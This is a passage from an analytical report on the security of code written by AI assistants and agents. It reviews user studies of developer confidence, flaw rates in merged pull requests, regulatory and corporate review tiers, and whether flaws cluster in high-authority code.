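| What is counted | Changes | Flawed | Rate |
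|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where a serious mistake is possible | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All proposed changes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Merged changes | 780 | 30 | 3.8% |
| Merged changes with a flaw the patterns reveal | 780 | 15 | 1.9% |

A laboratory test measures something like the first row, and a study of merged pull requests measures the last. Most of the drop between them comes from the choice of tasks. Review removes 40% of the flawed changes but lowers the rate only from 5% to 3.8%, because reviewers also reject many sound changes. For review alone to lower the rate from 50% to 3%, reviewers would have to reject 48 or 49 of every 50 flawed changes and accept every sound one.

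The comparison of functions supports this explanation. Nobody reviewed the models' versions, yet Semgrep flagged only 6–20% of them. The tasks came from ordinary projects, and many of the functions probably had nothing to do with security. The low rate for human pull requests, 4.6%, also supports it. A low rate in such a study is therefore normal for everyday code and doesn't show that agents have overcome the problems seen in laboratory tests.

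There is less evidence that review accounts for much of the difference. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier comparison across 157 projects, in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. If maintainers accept most of what agents submit, rejection can't remove many flaws unless they reject mainly insecure changes. Reviewers can also ask for corrections before merging, which acceptance rates don't show.

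Kraishan's data also cast doubt on formal review as the main reason for low rates of security smells. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had a review record, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, yet Codex had one of the lowest rates. Its users may have read the code before submitting it, or merged it after an informal look that left no record. They may also have given Codex safer tasks.

The detectors' limits affect the comparison with people as well as the overall rate. If agents avoid hard-coded passwords but leave out more permission checks, a search for text patterns will make them look safer than people. To test for this, researchers could take a random sample of pull requests from agents and people, identify those that needed a particular defence, and have experts check whether it was there. That would give separate vulnerability rates for agents and people on work that needs that defence,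 which none of these field studies provides.

The 2.9% applies to the mix of tasks that developers gave to agents in the first half of 2025. If developers now trust agents with more sensitive work, the rate could rise even as the agents improve. In the invented example, suppose that the share of tasks where a serious mistake is possible grows from 10% to 30%, while the agent's failure rate on those tasks falls from 50% to 30%. The share of its proposed changes that are flawed would then rise from 5% to 9%.

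## Developers' confidence in code written with an assistant

Because developers choose when to use an assistant, isolating its effect on their work takes an experiment rather than a study of real projects. Four experiments that set the same tasks for people with and without an assistant had mixed results. In the best known, people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The other three showed no clear effect on security. In the most recent of these three, professional developers were overconfident whether or not they had an assistant.

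### Five tasks with and without an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people small programming tasks. About two-thirds were undergraduates, and only 15% wrote code professionally. Thirty-three participants, chosen at random, got an assistant that ran on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone had two hours, could search the web, and knew that the problems concerned security. Participants with the assistant typed requests in a separate window and copied what they wanted into their own code.

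Two researchers rated every answer by hand. The table gives the share of secure answers for the five tasks they analysed, calculated from their published breakdown. Some secure answers didn't do what the task required, so the last two columns include only answers that were both secure and correct.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Secure and correct, with assistant | Secure and correct, without |
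|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a record to a SQL database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

In the encryption task, 17 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote clearly insecure code, often with a trivial cipher that replaces each letter with another. Two of the 14 without it did. One participant received code that used a sound form of encryption, which produces a tag for detecting changes to the message. The code didn't return the tag, so he assumed he didn't need it.

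In the signing task, the gap in fully secure answers rests on only four people, one who used the assistant and three who didn't. Most people in both groups (61% with the assistant and 64% without) made only the lesser mistake of relying on a poor source of random numbers. The answer was blank, didn't run or couldn't be rated for 36% of people with the assistant and 14% of those without.

In the file task, the assistant's code typically checked that a path began with the permitted folder's name but not where the path actually led. In the SQL task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote a query open to injection. For the group without it, Perry and colleagues give 7% (one of 14) in their text but 21% (three of 14) in their table. They report the difference between the groups as statistically significant, which fits only the 7% figure. At 21%, the difference could easily be due to chance.

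The C task says little about the assistant's influence, because Codex kept answering in JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly.

Perry and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for programming experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks were about half as high with the assistant. But this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the effect was not significant for any single task once they corrected for running several tests. Their conclusion that the assistant made code significantly less secure therefore depends on separate comparisons of particular outcomes, such as the use of insecure ciphers. The pattern is consistent across four tasks, but the comparison group had only 14 people.

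### Belief compared with actual security

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale. On all five tasks, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on average than people without it. On four of the five, they also wrote secure code less often, so their higher confidence on those tasks didn't reflect better code.

People's ratings of their own insecure code measure overconfidence more directly. In the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated it 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote insecure code without help. However, the 2.0 average apparently comes from just two people.

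People who trusted the assistant more tended to have less secure answers. In the file task, average trust in the assistant was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers. The signing task showed a similar gap (3.5 and 1.0), although only one person with the assistant had a secure answer. Distrust may have led people to check the code more carefully. Alternatively, people who already knew about security may have seen the flaws and trusted the assistant less as a result.

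### What participants with secure answers did differently

Perry and colleagues compared each final answer written with the assistant to the assistant's closest output and found that 87% of the secure answers had required significant edits. Insecure answers ranged from direct copies to heavily edited code, so editing alone did not guarantee security.

Participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs in the encryption task and 7% in the SQL task, compared with 22% and 25% for those without it. In the signing task, the two groups copied at almost the same rate.

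Secure answers more often followed requests that included a function's name and inputs, or asked for a small helper function instead of the whole solution. Many participants pasted the assistant's last answer into their next request, which tended to preserve its mistakes. One person did this repeatedly in the signing task and never questioned the library the assistant had first picked. In the file task, the people who succeeded either knew how to work out a path's real destination or found out by searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant search less.

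Participants could also raise the model's temperature to get more varied answers. In the encryption task, 20% of those who raised it wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left it at zero. The varied answers may have given participants better code to choose from, or people who experiment with settings may be more careful programmers.

Only 1% of the participants' requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety, although every participant knew the tasks were about security.

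### Students writing C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less reason to worry. In the study, 58 students had up to two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, like GitHub Copilot, but ran on a smaller Codex model. Three of the researchers then read all the code together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and marked every security flaw.

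Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which can show that any harm from the assistant is smaller than a chosen limit, because an ordinary significance test that finds no difference between two groups doesn't prove they are alike. They set the limit at a 10% higher rate of severe flaws per line of code. The result was significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). In the second comparison, the assisted students averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line.

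Part of that advantage comes from the choice of denominator, because the assisted students wrote more code. Their totals for functions that compiled look less favourable:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe flaws | 290 | 451 |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |

The rate of severe flaws per function was only 6% higher with the assistant, but the assisted students completed 47% more functions and so produced 56% more severe flaws in total. A company whose developers use the time they save to write more code could have more flaws to find even if its vulnerability rate stays the same.

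Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the flaws in the assisted students' code. The students wrote 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs. For one common memory error, the flawed code appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in the student's file in 17 of 24 cases. In the other seven, the student made the mistake first, and the model usually repeated it in later suggestions.

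*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) tested Copilot with 25 people, 23 of them students. Each person solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. The problems were to write a sign-in function and a function that carried out a list of transactions from a file. The researchers told participants to write secure code, then checked each working solution for 11 or 12 possible weaknesses.

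For the sign-in function, the median solution had two of the 11 weaknesses with or without Copilot. For the transactions, which people found harder, the median was between five and six of 12 with Copilot and seven without. The difference was not significant for either problem. Of the 17 people who solved both, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without. Asare and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Copilot may help with harder problems, because people who are struggling stop thinking about security while Copilot's code stays about as secure as before. The idea is worth testing, but 18 working solutions are too few to establish it.

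Their results on confidence also differ from Perry and colleagues'. In the transaction task, people without Copilot were less confident that their code was secure, and it was in fact slightly less secure. Overall confidence was still fairly high, with 58% of the ratings at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Why the early results disagree

The three studies' results for C differ less than their overall conclusions suggest. All three included C tasks, and none found clear harm from using an assistant on them. The evidence of harm comes from the Python and JavaScript tasks that only Perry and colleagues set.

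Those tasks often depended on using a safe library or method. Codex tended to produce code that used unsafe ones, sometimes including a library described as insecure in its documentation. Someone who copied the assistant's code might miss that warning, which they might have seen if they had looked up the library on the web. The shopping list task involved few such choices. Its flaws were mostly missing checks on memory, which were about equally common in code from students and from the model.

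The studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues counted an answer as secure only if it had no mistakes. Hardly any of the shopping-list programs would pass that test, since their functions averaged about two severe flaws each. Counting flaws per line or per function can reveal small differences between bad programs, but a program can score better on these counts and still be exploitable. Asare and colleagues' score weights every weakness equally, so a memory leak lowers it as much as an SQL injection.

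The way people received the code may matter too. In the first study they copied whole answers from a separate window, while in the other two they accepted or rejected short suggestions as they typed. Short suggestions might be easier to check, but nobody compared the two designs on the same tasks.

All three studies used early tools and mostly students. Codex and the first versions of Copilot were much weaker than current models, which usually avoid SQL injection in short pieces of code, so the 36% rate for the SQL task is probably out of date. The finding about confidence could hold for longer, because it depends partly on how people judge code.

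### Professional developers and a newer Copilot

The most recent of the four experiments addresses some of these weaknesses. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each developer did one of two tasks with Copilot, which by then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other without any AI tool. The developers were told that the researchers would assess the security of their code.

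One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using TLS, the standard that protects web traffic. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox through OAuth, which lets people grant a program access to their data without giving it their password.

Copilot made the developers much faster and, in the OAuth task, more successful. All 44 TLS programs worked, but developers took 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. In the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes.

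None of the programs that Mousavi and colleagues checked for security was fully secure, whether written with or without Copilot. No TLS program confirmed that the server's certificate belonged to the server it meant to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could impersonate that server. No OAuth program included two standard protections against someone who forges or intercepts part of the exchange. Because every program failed, these results can't show whether Copilot makes code more or less secure overall. The differences between the groups on individual mistakes were tiny. In the TLS task, for example, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot allowed an outdated version of the protocol or didn't specify a version, compared with 19 of 22 without it.

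The library's default settings mattered more than the assistant. Java checks by default that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate, and only three of the 44 developers switched this check off. Comparing the server's name with the certificate requires extra code, which none of them wrote.

The developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Nearly all of their solutions failed the researchers' strict standard for security, so nearly all who agreed must have been wrong, at least by that standard.

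| Task | Agreed, with Copilot | Agreed, without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connection | 64% | 77% |
| OAuth access to Gmail | 77% | 64% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Developers' confidence was higher with Copilot in one task and lower in the other, and the combined figures were the same with and without it. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on confidence. The lower figure for OAuth without Copilot may partly reflect unfinished work, since more than half of those developers had no working program. The result suggests that developers overestimate the security of difficult code with or without an assistant, and that researchers could wrongly blame the assistant if they had no comparison group.

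### Checking code and asking for security

These developers had two hours for two tasks that each took well under an hour on average with Copilot, but they apparently didn't use the spare time for checking. Only seven of the 44 mentioned security in their requests, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description.

One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. It wrote code that accepted any certificate and advised him to replace that part before real use. When he asked it to check the code again for security, Copilot fixed the problem. The other asked for a security review of his OAuth program and received advice about storing login tokens safely, but stopped without changing anything.

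Mousavi and colleagues then tried the same approach on the 38 chat sessions that were still available. At the end of each one, they asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 problems with the TLS version and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It didn't add or mention the two missing OAuth protections. A developer who requested such a review would have got better TLS code but might have wrongly concluded that the OAuth program was now safe.

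There is less evidence about coding agents. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers, who then completed security-related tasks with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. None included a security requirement in their first request, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. The researchers conclude that agents and assistants move security work from writing code to reviewing it, where the work competes with deadlines and developers do it less consistently.

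A security reminder helped some agents in LSCBench, but the developers in these studies rarely wrote one. Benchmark results without a reminder are therefore probably closer to what most developers get.

Bappy and colleagues report that participants trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, and that more years of experience didn't reliably lead to better security. Some participants had devised their own precautions, such as restricting what the agent may do, keeping templates for security requests, or asking about remaining risks once the code worked. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the agent caused any of these habits.

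Warnings may help developers avoid insecure code from an assistant. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received deliberately insecure answers from ChatGPT. Many developers trusted the answers, including a suggestion to use MD5, but security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use the insecure code.

None of these studies compares developers' confidence in an agent's code with their confidence in code they wrote themselves, and the results for assistants may not carry over to agents. Passing tests could make a developer too sure of an agent's code. But a large change by an agent may feel less familiar than a program built line by line, and a developer might trust it less.

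### Three separate claims

The claims that AI makes developers write worse code, feel surer of it and check it less each have evidence from different studies. People often combine the three when they summarise this research.

| Study | Is the code less secure? | Is the developer surer of it? | Does the developer check it less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Yes, on four of five tasks | Yes, on all five tasks | Indirect evidence from copying and editing |
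| Sandoval and colleagues | Little or no difference in rates | No result | Indirect evidence from accepted flaws |
| Asare and colleagues | No significant difference | Somewhat, on the harder task | Indirect evidence from copying and editing |
| Mousavi and colleagues | No significant difference | No significant difference | Indirect evidence from requests |
| Bappy and colleagues | No comparison group | No comparison group | Suggested by interviews and observation |

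The claim that developers check an assistant's code less carefully than their own is plausible but has the weakest support. Participants in Asare and colleagues' study accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions and later edited about a fifth of those, but many of the suggestions may have needed no changes. To show that developers check less, researchers would also have to measure how carefully they review their own code. One way to test the claim would be to hide the same flaws in several programs, tell some developers that a person wrote the code and others that an AI did, and record how long they read and which flaws they find.

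None of these studies shows that the gap between belief and security is larger for authentication or cryptography than for other tasks. Perry and colleagues set no login task. Their two cryptography tasks had the largest differences in secure answers between people with and without the assistant, at 22 and 18 percentage points, compared with 17 for file access and 14 for SQL. But each person in the group without the assistant accounts for seven points, so one or two different answers could change the order.

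Asare and colleagues counted flaws by type across both of their problems. They found four cases of improper authentication with Copilot and three without it, and two cases of improper authorization with Copilot and three without it. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Mousavi and colleagues' OAuth task is the closest to a realistic test of delegated access, but every program they analysed failed it, with or without Copilot.

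## Do flaws cluster in high-authority code?

Developers often misjudge the security of AI-written code, so teams that use a lot of it have to decide which changes to review most closely. If flaws cluster in high-authority code, strict review there will catch more of them than the same effort elsewhere. The best-known studies can't show whether flaws cluster this way, because they sort them by type, model, language or task size and don't record what the code could access when it ran. Even if flaws don't cluster, strict review of high-authority changes can be worthwhile, since a flaw there usually does more damage.

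### The concentration ratio

The concentration ratio is a tier's share of all flaws divided by its share of all changes. A ratio above 1 means that flaws cluster in that tier.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a web shop, and 100 of them are high-authority because they affect logins or payments. If 6% of those 100 changes and 4% of the other 900 contain a flaw, there are 6 flawed high-authority changes and 36 other flawed changes. The high-authority changes are 10% of all changes but 14.3% of the flawed ones (6 ÷ 42), so their concentration ratio is about 1.4 (14.3 ÷ 10).

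Flaws do cluster in the top tier here, but 36 of the 42 flawed changes (86%) are outside it. A team that reviewed only the top tier would miss those 36 even if its reviewers made no mistakes.

When each change counts as either flawed or sound, the ratio equals the tier's vulnerability rate divided by the overall rate (6% ÷ 4.2%). This limits how high the ratio can be. If two-thirds of all changes are flawed, no tier can have a ratio above 1.5, because no tier's rate can exceed 100%. A tier that contains 60% of all changes can't have a ratio above 1.7, because it can contain at most 100% of the flaws.

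The ratio also gives all flaws equal weight. Suppose a top-tier flaw does ten times as much damage as a flaw elsewhere. The 6 top-tier flaws then do 60 units of damage and the other 36 flaws do 36 units, so the top tier accounts for 62.5% of the expected damage. The table repeats the calculation for lower flaw rates in the top tier, with the rate elsewhere still at 4%.

| Flaw rate in top tier | Top-tier flaws | Other flaws | Concentration ratio | Top tier's share of damage |
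|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 36 | 1.4 | 62.5% |
| 4% | 4 | 36 | 1.0 | 53% |
| 2% | 2 | 36 | 0.5 | 36% |

If flaw rates are equal across tiers, flaws don't cluster, but the top tier still accounts for more than half of the expected damage with only a tenth of the changes. Even if the top tier's flaw rate is 2%, its average change has five times the expected damage of any other (0.2 units compared with 0.04). If every change takes the same time to review and review catches the same proportion of flaws, an hour spent on the top tier prevents more expected damage unless its flaw rate drops below 0.4%.

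These results depend heavily on the factor of ten, which is invented. If a top-tier flaw did only twice as much damage, the top tier would account for 25% of the expected damage at a flaw rate of 6% and 18% at 4%. A team therefore needs to estimate the damage as well as the flaw rate. The damage depends on how many customers a shop has, what data it holds about them and how quickly it would notice an attack.

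### How official rules draw the tiers

Governments already sort software in a similar way, mainly by the harm that a flaw could do. Executive Order 14028, a US order on cybersecurity from 2021, told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define critical software. Under NIST's definition, software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes:

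- It is designed to run with elevated privilege or to manage privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources.
- Its purpose is to control access to data or to operational technology, meaning systems that run physical equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust, such as protecting a network.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

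All five describe what the software can do or what depends on it, so the definition is close to a test of authority. None concerns how often such software has flaws.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* All products must meet the basic requirements, such as having no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers of products in the upper tiers face stricter rules on how they prove that they meet them.

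| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection systems, hypervisors (which run virtual computers) |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways |

A product category counts as important if its main function, such as controlling who can log in, is critical to the security of other products. It also counts if its function carries a significant risk of harm to many other products or to its users' health, security or safety. A product can meet this second test without controlling other systems. Class I includes, for example, internet-connected toys that film children or track their location.

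The Act defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of an incident's likelihood and the harm it would do, but its criteria for the two important classes mostly concern a product's function and the possible harm. Neither the US nor the EU scheme depends on evidence that products in the upper tiers have more flaws.

Under NIST's definition, a product can count as critical because it directly depends on a critical component. The EU Act instead classifies a product by its own core function, so a product that includes a firewall doesn't have to go through the stricter procedure for firewalls for that reason alone.

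Both schemes also classify whole products, whereas a reviewer has to classify individual changes. A password manager belongs in class I, but changing the colour of one of its buttons involves no authority over passwords. The Act has a separate test for changes, which defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the product goes on sale that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the manufacturer must check compliance again and may need a new assessment. This test separates changes into two groups but doesn't rank them.

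### How companies sort changes for review

Several companies sort changes by risk before reviewing them. Their published schemes use the code's authority only indirectly and cover changes in general, not AI-written ones specifically.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives a detailed account of one such scheme. The internet infrastructure company uses several specialised AI reviewers, along with a coordinator that combines their findings. A simple rule determines which reviewers examine a change:

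| Tier | Which changes | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines and 20 files | Coordinator and one general reviewer |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines and 20 files | Coordinator, code quality, documentation and others |
| Full | Anything larger, or any change to a file with a security-related path | Coordinator and all specialists, including security |

The whole change goes to full review if it includes even one file in a folder named "auth" or "crypto". This sorts code only roughly by authority, but it takes little effort and works before anyone has read the code.

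Its weakness is that small changes outside those folders may not get a security reviewer. Suppose a developer removes the ownership check from a function that displays invoices in "invoices/views.py". The change affects one line and the path doesn't suggest security, so it would go to the trivial tier. The general reviewer might notice the missing check, but a spelling correction in the "auth" folder would get a more thorough review.

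sysdesign-wiki, a website about system design, lists 24,529 trivial, 27,558 lite and 78,611 full reviews in the scheme's first 30 days. About 60% of reviews were therefore in the top tier, many of them perhaps because of their size. Based on the average cost of a review in each tier, the scheme cost about 29% less than giving every change a full review. That is a useful saving, but a tier with 60% of the reviews does little to identify the few changes that need the most care.

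Qodo, which sells an automated code reviewer, built a similar tool because AI assistance was producing more pull requests than a fixed review budget could cover. It warns about small changes that loosen an authorization check inside a larger restructuring. Cloudflare's rule would send such a restructuring to full review if it exceeded 100 lines, but might assign the same loosened check to the trivial tier if it were submitted by itself.

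In VirtusLab's *AI Quick Scan*, a model rates the risk of each pull request, which determines whether it gets a more expensive review. The model considers whether the affected paths are critical, sensitive or standard, and how large and complex the change is. However, it receives only the changed lines and about 50 lines of surrounding code for each block. Those lines may not show which database account the program uses, so the model could easily misjudge the program's authority.

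The guide *Code Review That Scales* (2025) comes closer to sorting by authority. In one example, a small internal tool uses a credential to call a service that can change stored records. Without the credential, the tool would need only checks that it builds and passes its tests. Declaring the credential adds two tasks, one about the authentication boundary and one about the history of secrets. The reviewer then has to find out which operations the credential permits. The method depends on somebody declaring the credential, so a team would need a way to detect when an agent has added one without declaring it.

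### Why flaw types are a poor guide to authority

To draw conclusions about authority from existing research, one has to assume that some types of flaws usually occur in high-authority code. Missing permission checks seem to belong in the top tier, while mistakes in handling file names seem more routine. A profile picture upload shows why this can be wrong. This code uses Flask, a Python framework for websites:

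```python
upload = request.files["avatar"]
path = "/srv/shop/avatars/" + upload.filename
upload.save(path)
```

The code saves a customer's picture in the "avatars" folder under the uploaded file's name. In a path traversal attack, someone uploads a file named "../app.py". If "/srv/shop/app.py" is the shop's main program and the server process has permission to overwrite it, the attacker's file replaces it. The next time the shop restarts, the server runs the attacker's code, which can read the customer database and use the shop's payment key.

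These three lines have nothing to do with logins or payments, but a flaw in them gives an attacker access to everything the server process can reach. The same attack fails if that process can write only to the "avatars" folder. The code's authority therefore depends on file permissions set outside it, and a reviewer who knows only that the change concerns profile pictures would probably put it in the wrong tier.

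Other types of flaws can be misleading in either direction:

| Flaw | First guess | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check (CWE-862) | High authority | The page shows only the staff canteen's menu |
| Hard-coded password (CWE-798) | High authority | The password opens an empty test database |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Low authority | An administrator opens the page, and the script acts in his account |
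| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Medium authority | The search page uses a database account that can delete every table |

Command injection can also occur in code that runs with high privileges. In one task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents must write a service that mounts storage (makes a disk or network drive available to the computer). Operating systems usually reserve mounting for administrators, so injected commands might run with an administrator's rights.

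Authority can also pass through code that looks harmless. A function that compares two strings may be in a folder called "utils", but if the login system uses it to check tokens, a mistake in it can let an attacker log in. A reviewer would have to give the function the tier of the most powerful code that calls it. Even then, the tier can become outdated without a code change, such as when an administrator runs the program under a more powerful account.

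Reviewers also have to choose a tier before they know whether a change has a flaw, or what type. For example, a change to the product search may contain an access-control flaw if the search reveals unannounced products. A high rate of access-control flaws would therefore not show that most of them are in a tier defined in advance as "login and permission code".

### The case for clustering

The best evidence for clustering is that agents rarely enforce rules that nobody has stated. Many high-authority functions exist mainly to enforce such rules, such as who may issue a refund or which internal systems a server may contact. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents did worst on weaknesses that depend on unstated policies. Their low success rates on information exposure and server-side request forgery are particularly relevant, because those flaws let an attacker read private data or use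 the server's access.

Permissive defaults may be part of the problem. When security experts examined GLM-5.3's failed attempts, they found that its code tended to allow actions by default if the specification was ambiguous. The model also wrote security checks that the program never called. In high-authority code, either mistake could let anyone use a powerful function.

Studies that rely on scanners may also understate the problem, because scanners rarely detect missing permission checks. Theori's comparison of a small and a large application also suggests that the problem may be understated, since access control made up a larger share of the flaws in the large one.

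However, the clustering in the benchmark is weak. The four families that depend most on unstated policies (access control, input validation, request forgery and information exposure) make up 37% of the tasks and 43% of the working but vulnerable solutions, calculated from the published figures. If these families counted as a tier, its concentration ratio would be about 1.2, and the ratio for access control alone would be 1.1. The agents did badly on nearly everything, and because roughly two-thirds of all attempts were working but vulnerable, the ratio could not exceed about 1.5.

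The benchmark also contains only features that once had a vulnerability. In everyday work, an agent might handle hundreds of simple permission checks correctly for every difficult one it gets wrong.

### The case against clustering

Blain and Noiseux's results are the clearest counterexample, since the code that sounds most security-critical was flawed less often than average. The rates were 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography, compared with 55.8% overall. Every category had the same number of tasks, so these rates give concentration ratios of about 0.8 and 0.4.

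But the authentication figure is weak evidence about missing login checks, and the two categories with ratios clearly above 1, integer arithmetic and memory allocation, may also include high-authority code. Much of the code in operating systems and routers is in C, where these mistakes are most dangerous, and the EU Act puts both products in class I. The results therefore support clustering if the top tier contains operating systems, but contradict it if the top tier contains login pages.

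Evidence from real projects also suggests that most flaws introduced by AI are in ordinary code. Wang and colleagues at Peking University and Tencent found that only 9.6% of the vulnerabilities they attributed to AI involved access control. They conclude that the flaws come from unsafe coding patterns rather than from complex business logic or permission bypasses.

They also found signs that developers use AI less where mistakes have serious consequences. Their detector labelled about 45% of C# files as AI-written, compared with 27% of C files and 25% of Java files. For each language, they subtracted AI's share of vulnerability fixes from its share of newly introduced vulnerabilities. The difference was 7.6 percentage points for C# and 4.9 for PHP, but only 2.5 for C and 0.4 for Rust. They infer that AI adds less risk in low-level software, which often has a lot of authority.

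This evidence is weak. The detector is inaccurate, and nobody can calculate a concentration ratio from the 9.6% without knowing how much access-control code AI wrote. Programming language is also a poor guide to authority, because an online shop written in PHP may hold thousands of customers' addresses. The paper is also inconsistent. Its figures by language show AI introducing a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but its account of 2022 and 2023 describes AI's share of fixes as consistently higher.

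Another argument against clustering is that developers get help with high-authority code. Established frameworks provide login systems, and maintainers take longer to review pull requests about security. This help could make finished high-authority code safer than average even if agents' first drafts were worse.

A low ratio in finished code would therefore be poor evidence against strict review. If reviewers fix half of the six top-tier flaws in the original example and none of the 36 others, the top tier has 3 of the 39 remaining flaws, and its ratio falls from 1.4 to about 0.8. A manager who saw only the finished code might conclude that the top tier needs less review, even though strict review caused the low ratio.

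### Why the question remains open

The evidence on both sides is too weak to show whether flaws cluster in high-authority code. Blain and Noiseux report results by type of weakness and by model. Wu and colleagues add programming language and task size, and Wang and colleagues add the purpose of each file. None of them recorded which accounts, keys or data the code could use. Companies may have flaw rates by level of authority for their own software, but the main public studies don't provide them.

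Differences in detection could even reverse the result. In the example with 6 flaws in the top tier and 36 elsewhere, a scanner might find two-thirds of the ordinary flaws but only one-third of the top-tier ones, because many of those are missing checks. It would then report 2 flaws in the top tier and 24 elsewhere, which gives a ratio of about 0.8 instead of the true 1.4. The study would wrongly report that flaws are rarer in the top tier.

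Counting the flaws found at a company with review tiers could cause the opposite error. Stricter reviews find more flaws, so code in the top tier would seem worse even if all the code were equally flawed. To avoid this, the company would have to review a random sample of ordinary changes just as strictly.

A proper test would start by recording each program's authority from its deployment settings, including its database permissions, the secrets it can read and the systems it can contact. Two people could separately sort the programs into tiers by authority before anyone looked for flaws. Security experts would then examine changes from every tier in the form agents first submitted them, where possible without knowing which tier each change came from.

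The test would also need to be large. If six of 100 top-tier changes had flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Researchers would need about 1,900 changes in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 4%. A smaller study could still rule out extreme clustering, because larger differences take fewer changes to detect.

### What each answer means for review

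If flaws cluster strongly in high-authority code, a team should put most of its effort into the top tier, especially into writing down the rules agents tend to miss. For the invoice function, a reviewer could specify who may see which invoices, then test the function from each kind of account.

Using a second model might help there too. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best model produced functional and secure code for 25% of tasks, but at least one of the six models succeeded on 44%. The researchers therefore suggest that one model could review another's work. But no model succeeded on the other 56% of tasks, so a second model can't replace a person who knows the rules. The experiment also didn't test how well models review each other's code.

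Strict review requires changes of a manageable size as well as good reviewers. According to Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews*, as pull requests grow, reviewers spend more time moving between files than thinking about what the code does, and may approve it without fully understanding it. A team could require agents to submit high-authority changes separately, so that a change to a permission rule isn't mixed in with hundreds of lines of routine edits.

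If flaws don't cluster, the top tier still deserves strict review because of the damage a flaw there could do, but the other tiers need more than a quick look. Automated scanning helps with unsafe queries and similar mistakes, but it can miss flaws. CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had proved with their solver in a preliminary experiment. For the other tiers, a team may do better to use frameworks with safe defaults, which prevent some mistakes throughout the code.

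Another option is to reduce the authority of ordinary code. If a search page can read only the product table, or an upload function can write only to one folder, a flaw in either gives an attacker much less, even when reviewers miss it. Limiting authority also makes it easier to sort changes into tiers, because reviewers can be more confident that a change in a lower tier has little authority.

Until the answer is known, a team can plan as if flaws don't cluster and collect its own evidence. For example, a company with 20,000 ordinary changes a year could review a random 5% of them as strictly as its top tier. If 4% of those 1,000 changes were flawed and the reviewers found every flaw, they would find about 40 flawed changes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Comparing that rate with the top tier's would show whether flaws cluster in the company's own high-authority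 code. The sample would also reveal changes that the sorting rule had put in the wrong tier.
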